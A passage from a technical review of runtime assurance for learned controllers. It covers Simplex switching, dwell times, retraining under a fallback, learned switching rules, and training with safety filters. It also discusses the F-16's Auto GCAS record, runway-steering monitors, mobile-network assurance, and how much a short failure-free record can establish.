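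A minimum dwell time also limits alternation, by keeping a controller in charge for a fixed period after each switch. It addresses a further problem: switching between two stable controllers can make a plant unstable. A stable controller may let a deviation grow before shrinking it, and if every switch comes during the growth, the deviation keeps getting larger. Suppose that t minutes after a switch, the deviation is at most Me^(−rt) times its size at the switch. It is certain to have shrunk by the next switch if each controller runs for longer than

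τ = ln(M)/r.

With M = 2 and r = 0.1 per minute, the minimum dwell time is about 7 minutes. Nobody has such a bound for an unproved learned controller, so Simplex designs apply the minimum to the fallback. The delivery robot's 12.45 seconds was the slowest recovery found in simulation, so the fallback usually kept control longer than necessary. An average dwell time allows some quick switches if they are rare enough, but it needs closer monitoring.

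In their later design, Jäger and colleagues dropped the fixed wait. Control returns to the learned controller once the robot is inside a small region around its path where the fallback is known to be stable. They tried three return thresholds and found no systematic effect on how well the robot followed its path. In three runs on a real urban route, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver needed an average of one intervention per run, the longest lasting 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude switches at the start and end of the route, which came from jumps in the path data.

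When Jäger and colleagues' module estimated curvature from a short stretch of path, noise caused needless switches. A longer stretch reduced these switches but smoothed out sharp bends, so the module could miss a real danger. They used the longer stretch on the real robot, which meant fewer false alarms but somewhat less safety.

### Smooth transfer

A sudden change of command can disturb the process as well as wear out equipment. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives pacemakers as an example of devices sensitive to tiny changes in control. Its method blends the two controllers' commands, as Singletary and colleagues did on the X-62, but uses reinforcement learning to choose the weights.

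Jäger and colleagues object that mixtures are hard to prove safe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands may steer straight into it. A mixture can also bring in the fallback earlier than necessary, which makes the system more conservative.

Gradual transfer is easier to justify when returning control to the learned controller than when switching to the fallback. The server room can reduce its cooling from full power over several minutes, which uses only a little extra energy. A gradual switch to the fallback, however, delays protection. If the fallback took five minutes to raise the cooling from zero to full power, the room would warm by a further 0.9 °C, so the threshold for switching to it would have to be 0.9 °C lower.

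### Neural Simplex

Early Simplex designs disabled a controller after an unsafe command until someone re-enabled it by hand. That makes sense if the controller would only repeat its mistake. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, return control automatically and use the time under the fallback to correct the network:

1. As in ordinary Simplex, the fallback takes over if the network's command would take the plant outside the fallback's safe set within one time step.
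2. The rejected command never reaches the plant, but it becomes a training example with a large penalty.
3. While the fallback controls the plant, the network keeps proposing commands in "shadow mode". A simulator computes where each command would have led one step later, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the network from the results.
4. The decision module returns control when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary, or when a simulation shows that the retrained network would not trigger another switch for a set number of steps.

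In one test, a simulated rover had to reach a target among obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it needed 0.2 metres to brake, and the fallback took over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. The learned controller regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away, which ruled out another switch for the next four steps.

The network had already trained for 5 million steps. In 10,000 further runs, the fallback took over in 456 and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which updated the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points. Runs with an unsafe command had fallen from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. With another 3 million steps of ordinary training instead, 78 runs were unsafe and 879 reached the target. Retraining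 was more efficient because it concentrated on situations near the switching boundary.

After 20,000 updates, though, the average reward was slightly worse than before retraining, and more runs ended without reaching the target in time. The rover still needs its envelope because eight unsafe runs remain.

The second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only stop the insulin pump, because nothing in the system can counteract an excessive dose. The network gave unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. In the third case, an inverted pendulum, the number of such runs fell from 976 to zero. Phan and colleagues had deliberately cut short the initial training in these two cases, so the results are weaker evidence than the rover's on whether retraining improves a good controller. In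 all three cases, the simulator that supplied the training data also served as the plant, which raises the same doubt as the digital-twin tests of cooling controllers.

### Learning when to switch

Improving the switching rule can also reduce conservatism. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the classical rule is safe but unnecessarily restrictive. Suppose a plant can be in state A or B. The fallback keeps it safe from A but would cause an accident from B. The main controller moves the plant from A to B and then straight back to A, which is always safe, but the classical rule never lets the plant leave A.

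Miller and colleagues train a neural network to choose between the controllers. It earns a reward for each step under the main controller and a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. They prove that the best switching rule is safe, if any safe rule exists, when the penalty is

r_max / [γⁿ(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest reward per step, n is the number of plant states, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The total reward can never exceed r_max/(1 − γ). A fixed rule that ever reaches an unsafe state does so within n steps, when the discounted penalty still outweighs every possible reward.

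With γ = 0.995 and only n = 10,000 states, the penalty would be more than 10²⁴ times the largest reward. The experiments used the length of a run, at most 400 steps, in place of n. This reduces the penalty to about 1,500 times the largest reward but covers safety only for that many steps. The theorem also applies only to the best possible rule, which training may not find.

In simulated car following, the learned rule left the main controller in charge 54 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent under a rule based on reachability analysis. For an aircraft following another among obstacles, the figures were 89 and 65 per cent. The learned rule did worse in two other scenarios, scoring 53 per cent against 78 for a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and 47 against 54 for a fleet of four. It had no safety failures in 100 randomised runs of each scenario, but a rule that failed in 3 per cent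 of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 runs of one scenario without a failure.

In the example with states A and B, the better switching rule is safe only because the main controller reliably returns to A, so retraining that controller may make the rule unsafe. Another drawback is that a neural network replaces the decision module, which is the part engineers most need to verify.

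### Whether to train with the envelope active

An envelope can prevent accidents during training, as shields do, but researchers disagree over whether the learner then comes to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers on a pendulum and two spacecraft-docking tasks, then tested each one with the envelope on and off. These are the results for one learning algorithm, PPO, on docking in two dimensions with a Simplex envelope and an explicit safe set:

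| Training method | Docked, envelope on | Docked, envelope off | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No envelope, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 |
| No envelope, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.0 |
| Envelope, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 |
| Envelope, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 |
| Envelope, learning from the replacement commands | 0% | 0% | 371 |

The success rate alone is misleading. The controllers in the third row docked almost as often without the envelope, but they broke a speed limit in about two-thirds of the steps. Dependence on the envelope was clearer with an implicit safe set. When the envelope was off, the success rate fell from 92 to 34 per cent without a penalty and from 73 to 46 per cent with one. Dependence did not always develop, and it varied with the random numbers used in training.

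Phan and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on the pendulum. Networks that learned from the fallback's replacement commands gave unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unsafe commands gave none. This counts against Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit rewards to the replacement action, although that approach worked for a second algorithm on Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum.

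*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports training with the envelope in place. It proves that an ideal filter, which blocks every unsafe action and nothing else, does not reduce the performance a learner can eventually reach, because the best safe controller would never choose the blocked actions. The result requires the same filter in training and in service, so the learned controller can rely on it. Real filters also block some safe actions, and the proof does not rule out a loss of performance from this.

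Other ablations support training with the envelope if it will stay in place. In *FAITH* (2026), a learner that trained without its filter earned lower rewards once the filter was added, because it had not adapted to the filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the envelope and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadrotor. Both were removed together, so the test does not show which one helped lengthen the wait.

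In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), training with the full combination of filtering, penalties and other changes took five times as long as ordinary training. A barrier filter could be much faster than the predictive filter used in that paper.

If the envelope will always stay on the plant, the evidence favours training the learner with it and penalising each intervention. A learner that relies on hundreds of interventions per run may stay safe, but it is using its last safeguard for routine control, so any fault in the envelope is immediately dangerous.

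### Measuring the cost in a real plant

Three measurements would settle most of the dispute for a particular plant: how often the envelope intervenes, how much time the fallback spends in control, and how much performance the plant loses. Operators should record the cause of each intervention, because they can reduce false alarms by improving the detector but need a better controller if the dangers were real.

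The share of time the main controller is in control is a poor measure of performance. Miller and colleagues' car-following rule used the main controller 65 per cent of the time when they rewarded it for doing so, but only 6 per cent of the time when they rewarded it for staying in the right place behind the leader. It followed at nearly the same distance in both cases.

The envelope can also greatly reduce performance even when interventions are rare. A controller trained to avoid the thresholds, or confined to a narrow range as Google's was, may never trigger the fallback and still miss most of the possible savings. Removing the envelope to measure the loss would be unsafe, but operators can compare two settings that are both proved safe. In the server room, they could alternate weeks of 5-minute checks with weeks of 1-minute checks, which raise the threshold from 22.5 to 24.5 °C, and compare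 energy use at similar loads. Adding weeks under the conventional controls alone would show how much energy the learned controller saves at each setting.

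## Evidence from aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants

Aircraft and vehicles are a harder test of runtime assurance than cooling plants, because a late intervention can kill someone. Cooling plants change over minutes, and breaking a limit often only makes a room warm. The evidence comes in four grades. Simulations replace the aircraft, vehicle or plant with a computer model. Test rigs use a real machine in a laboratory. Live trials run a machine in realistic conditions for a limited time, under expert supervision. In routine service, ordinary operators use the system every day.

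### How the F-16's automatic pull-up works

The best-documented case in routine service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

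The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a system with a monitor and an avoidance controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a collision is imminent, the avoidance controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. An aircraft flying at speed v, with an acceleration a at right angles to its path, follows an arc of radius v²/a. If it starts in a dive at angle γ, it loses a height of

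v²(1 − cos γ)/a

before it is level. A 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend the path, because gravity cancels roughly one. At 600 miles per hour in a 45-degree dive, the arc takes about 1,760 feet. If the aircraft first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 620 feet, so the pull-up must begin about 2,400 feet above the ground. At half that speed, 750 feet would be enough.

The right moment to intervene therefore depends heavily on speed and dive angle, so the monitor keeps updating its predicted path during the flight. The F-22 has a simpler version. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that its pilots set a minimum altitude, which the software treats as the ground. This differs from the predictive version much as a fixed Simplex threshold differs from a run-time check. A fixed floor is easier to compute, but a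 floor high enough for the fastest dive is needlessly high for a slow one.

Slower aircraft cannot climb as steeply as a fighter, but they can turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of the system, describes at least three manoeuvres for them: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. The monitor can wait as long as one of the three still works, so extra manoeuvres should mean fewer needless interventions. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) reports that NASA's live trials on a small uncrewed aircraft had noticeably fewer nuisance interventions with several possible paths than with one.

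Engineers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and avoid hitting the ground. To meet the first requirement, the software switches itself off if it can't verify the aircraft's attitude (which way up it is and where its nose points), because a pull-up in the wrong direction could cause a crash. The second requirement matters because pilots tend to turn off a system that keeps interrupting them.

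### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country was training over Arizona in an F-16. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

The student pilot was unconscious and could not respond to warnings. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been losing at least 900 feet per second during the fall, and at 900 feet per second it would drop 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. According to Lockheed Martin,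 the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

Auto GCAS acted as a recovery controller in this case, which is strong evidence that such a design can work in a real emergency with a real aircraft's sensors and actuators.

### Counting the saves

Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, gave these figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a 2 December report on Israel's decision to buy the system. Lockheed Martin's website gives the same figures without a date, so the count may be older than the speech. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives an earlier total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

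These figures leave out the F-22, for which the count depends on what qualifies as a save. Popular Science describes three incidents, in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three, but Lockheed Martin counts only the one in 2020, when a disoriented pilot over Alaska was diving upside down at about 600 miles per hour. In 2016, the software only sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered the aircraft, but the Safety Center called it a save because the pilot had not noticed the descent. With the F-22s, the total is 13 to 15 aircraft.

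A count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. The FAA VAIL Project partly addresses this by reporting that no F-16 with Auto GCAS had crashed in this way in more than eight years. But F-16s have continued to crash after their pilots lost consciousness. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash of 4 April 2018 describes a display pilot who passed out after pulling 8.56 g, was completely incapacitated for about five seconds and died on impact. This crash would count against Auto GCAS only if the aircraft carried the system and it was switched on. Popular Science reports that about two-thirds of Air Force F-16s had it, so counting the system's failures requires checking whether each crashed aircraft was equipped with it.

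Even a record without failures would be too short to establish a very high success rate. Suppose Auto GCAS has faced exactly 12 real emergencies and succeeded in all of them. A system with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Supporting that figure to the same standard from emergencies alone would require 149 successes without a failure.

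Flight tests provide evidence faster. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that before the system entered service, testers flew 141 hours and completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries, or about one every five minutes. Some of the recoveries were over the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Because testers chose the situations, the tests may not resemble the emergencies that pilots get into.

### From a human pilot to a learned controller

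Auto GCAS protects human pilots, so only part of its record applies to neural networks. The mechanism would work for either, because the prediction and the pull-up do not depend on whether a pilot or a network put the aircraft into the dive. The record also shows that engineers can design a system to intervene late enough that operators accept it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting the system to two more types of aircraft.

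When Auto GCAS can't verify its sensor readings, it switches itself off and leaves control to a trained pilot, who is usually flying safely. This response does not suit an envelope around a learned controller, because switching the envelope off would leave the unproved controller in charge when the sensors may be wrong. That envelope needs either a fallback that can work with poor readings or a person ready to take over.

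Returning control to a neural network also differs from returning it to a pilot. The student in 2016 was awake by the end of the pull-up and unlikely to repeat the dive, but a network that dives in response to certain readings will dive again when it next receives them, unless someone has retrained it or the envelope delays the return of control.

The biggest difference may be how often the envelope has to act. Lockheed Martin says that more than 600 F-16s of two types carried the system. If 600 aircraft had carried it throughout its 12 years in service, there would have been about one save for every 600 aircraft-years. Learned controllers can need far more interventions, and some needed hundreds in a single run in the training experiments by Hamilton and colleagues. An envelope that fails once in a thousand interventions could therefore fail within days when used with a poor network, even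 if it might never fail with a good pilot.

An F-16 also has a well-understood model and one manoeuvre that works from most flight conditions. Many industrial plants have neither.

### Neural networks on a runway and in the air

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 sets out a runtime assurance architecture for complex functions on aircraft. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center and Boeing, presents a design based on this standard for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The network therefore acts as a sensor, and the danger is that it estimates the aircraft's position wrongly.

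A monitor checks the network's output and other signals either once or ten times per second against rules in temporal logic. One rule raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for about ten seconds. Brief errors do not trigger the alarm because the steering controller can correct them. After a serious violation, a switch replaces the network with a fallback. The fallback could be dead reckoning, which estimates position from past speed and direction, or a procedure that stops the aircraft and contacts a remote operator.

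He and colleagues set the limits by running the system in a flight simulator from many starting positions and varying how far the aircraft could stray from the centreline before a run counted as a failure. With a limit of 30 feet almost every run failed, and with 40 feet about half succeeded. Runs that started left of the centreline did much better than those that started right of it, which suggests a gap in the training data or a problem with the cameras or the steering. Such tests can reveal weaknesses that an average score would hide, but they do not prove that the aircraft is safe from every starting position.

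He and colleagues also simulated dirt or an insect on the lens. A range check on the network's output catches an absurd position, but not a plausible wrong one. If the aircraft drifts towards the grass while the network reports that it is on the centreline, every rule based on that estimate is still satisfied. The design therefore lets the monitor use independent data, such as a second sensor. All the reported results are initial and come from simulation. Following the standard's architecture does not make the system certified, and they leave the version suitable for certification to later work.

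Learned controllers have also flown full-size aircraft. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack* (2026) reports that an AI agent manoeuvred the X-62 VISTA, the modified F-16 described earlier, to escape a simulated missile while two pilots kept their hands off the controls. MiGFlug sells flights in fighter jets, so this is a weak source for technical detail. Singletary and colleagues had tested their barrier-based safety system on the same aircraft with a human issuing the dangerous commands. The trials show that a learned agent can fly the aircraft and that a safety system can protect it. Testing the agent and the safety system together would require separate flights, with a record of every intervention.

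### A pendulum and a rover in Pisa

Giorgio Buttazzo's group in Pisa has tested the Simplex architecture on real machines controlled by deep learning. Nesti and colleagues describe two case studies. The first uses a Furuta pendulum, which has a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The pole topples within a fraction of a second unless a motor keeps correcting it, so this study tests whether the system reacts quickly enough. The second uses a small four-wheeled rover with a camera and LiDAR to test whether the method works with limits set by hand.

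Each machine uses a single chip, which a hypervisor divides into two virtual machines. The hypervisor is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and controls which parts of it each virtual machine may use. One virtual machine runs the neural networks under an ordinary operating system such as Linux, and has no direct access to the motors. The other reads the sensors, drives the motors, and runs the fallback and the safety monitor, typically under an operating system that guarantees when each task will run.

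This separation addresses late commands as well as bad ones. Software for neural networks is usually designed to be fast on average, and a result can occasionally arrive very late. The monitor can treat a missed deadline like an unsafe command and switch to the fallback. The hypervisor also reserves memory bandwidth and divides the cache, the chip's fast local memory, so that heavy work in one virtual machine slows the other less.

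Jagtap and colleagues concluded that full isolation requires two boards. Nesti and colleagues argue that a second board is often too large, heavy or power-hungry for an autonomous machine. Their compromise separates the two sides better than the containers on the drone described earlier, but a fault in the shared chip or hypervisor could still stop both.

They report that the architecture handled unsafe behaviour by the learned components effectively on both machines, and that the fallback helped prevent failures. These tests are evidence that the monitor, the switch and the fallback work together on real hardware. They are better evidence about timing and communication than a simulation, which may leave out the delays that make a switch come too late. However, tests on two laboratory machines cannot show how the design would perform over years of wear, bad weather and software updates.

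### Chemical plants and electricity grids

The studies of learned control in process plants and power networks described earlier were all done in simulation, and only Zhang's power-grid agent has an automatic handover during operation. Simulation lets researchers safely study failures that no plant operator would permit, such as an overheating reactor. But it includes faults such as corroded valves and mislabelled sensors only if someone adds them.

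Hobbs and colleagues name nuclear power stations, passenger aircraft and medical devices among the systems where verification and certification are the largest barriers to autonomous control. Finding a usable fallback is also difficult. For example, neither stopping nor holding the present settings is necessarily safe for a reactor in the middle of a start-up.

### Telephone networks with many learned controllers

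Telecommunications, by contrast, lacks a safety envelope. In *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, Belter and Głąbowski (2026) review research on mobile networks in which AI adjusts radio settings, computing resources and energy use. They find many tools for automating decisions but no unified way to check that the decisions remain safe together.

Simplex normally has one main controller and one decision module. A mobile network may have dozens of controllers from different suppliers, all changing the same equipment. Suppose two transmitters can each serve 100 users, and 90 users are connected. An energy-saving controller checks that one transmitter is enough and turns the other off. At the same moment, a traffic controller calculates a capacity of 200 and moves 60 more users into the area. Each decision would be acceptable on its own, but together they leave 150 users on a transmitter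 built for 100.

Existing safeguards in open radio networks mostly follow fixed rules. They suppress one action when actions conflict, or restore the old settings after performance has dropped. Restoring them is reasonable when the harm is a few minutes of slow connections, but it comes too late for an aircraft. A digital twin of the network can predict the result of an action, but Belter and Głąbowski point out that a prediction does not determine whether the action should be allowed under present conditions.

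Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision. For the energy-saving decision above, the assumption would be that no more than 100 users are connected. If the traffic controller tried to exceed that limit, the assurance layer would block the move or turn the second transmitter back on. So far they have an initial architecture and a formal model, and they leave experiments to future work. A fallback for the whole network would raise another problem because it would have to take over from many controllers at once.

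The same gap could occur in any plant that adds learned controllers one at a time. A proof that an envelope is safe for one controller accounts for the others only if their actions stay within the disturbances the proof allows.

### Grading the cases

| Case | Main controller | Protection | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS on F-16s | Human pilot | Path prediction and automatic pull-up | Routine service |
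| X-62 flights by Singletary and colleagues | Human pilot | Barrier function and backup turn | Live trial |
| X-62 flights reported by MiGFlug | AI agent | Two pilots aboard | Live trial |
| Delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues, urban route | Neural network | Stored safe regions and two fallbacks | Live trial, three runs |
| Pendulum and rover of Nesti and colleagues | Neural networks | Simplex on a divided chip | Test rig |
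| Runway steering by He and colleagues | Neural network as position sensor | Logical rules and a fallback | Simulation |
| Reactor of Chan and colleagues | Learned model | Penalty for uncertain actions | Simulation |
| Process plants of Jang and colleagues | Learned controllers | Approval test before deployment | Simulation |
| Zhang's power network | Learned controller | Uncertainty gate and solver | Simulation |
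| Mobile networks in Belter and Głąbowski's review | Many AI controllers | Proposed check of shared assumptions | Untested proposal |

The only case in the table that is in routine service has a human as its main controller. Google's cooling system, which is not in the table, has used a learned controller in regular operation, but its fallback has no published proof. None of these cases combines a learned main controller, a proved safety envelope and years of ordinary use.

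### What a short record can establish

Reports on these systems, like those on cooling plants, seldom include the figures needed to estimate a failure rate: the hours of operation, the number of interventions, and every case in which the envelope acted too late or was switched off. Developers have little reason to publish such cases, and near misses that nobody notices are not recorded.

Complete records would still be too short for the strictest standards. If failures occur at random with a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt). This falls to 5 per cent when

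λ = 3.0/t,

so t hours without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates higher than 3.0/t. With one failure the limit rises to 4.7/t, and with two to 6.3/t.

In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it is expected no more than once in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Showing this by experience alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log those hours, and nobody could change the software during that time.

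An envelope can reduce this burden by splitting the problem in two. Suppose the main controller needs rescuing d times per hour, and each rescue fails with probability p. If the two are independent, the accident rate is

d × p.

With one rescue every 1,000 hours, a target of one accident in a billion hours requires p to be one in a million. Testers could show this with 3 million successful recoveries. At the pace of the Auto GCAS tests, that would take about 264,000 flight hours, roughly 11,000 times fewer than 3 billion. If all of the 1,600 recoveries in those tests succeeded, they show only that p is below about 0.2 per cent. With one rescue every 1,000 hours, that puts the accident rate below about two per million hours.

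The formula also shows why Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance is not a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. If a learned controller needed intervention every hour instead of every 1,000 hours, the accident rate would be 1,000 times higher with the same envelope. Retraining can change d, so operators would have to measure it again for each new version.

The weakest assumption is that the network and the monitor fail independently. A faulty position sensor could lead the network into danger and also prevent the monitor from detecting it, so rescues would fail most often when they were most needed. A proof that the recovery manoeuvre works can replace millions of test recoveries, but only for plants that match the proof's model. Engineers would still need operating data on how often sensors, actuators and computers fail to meet the proof's assumptions.
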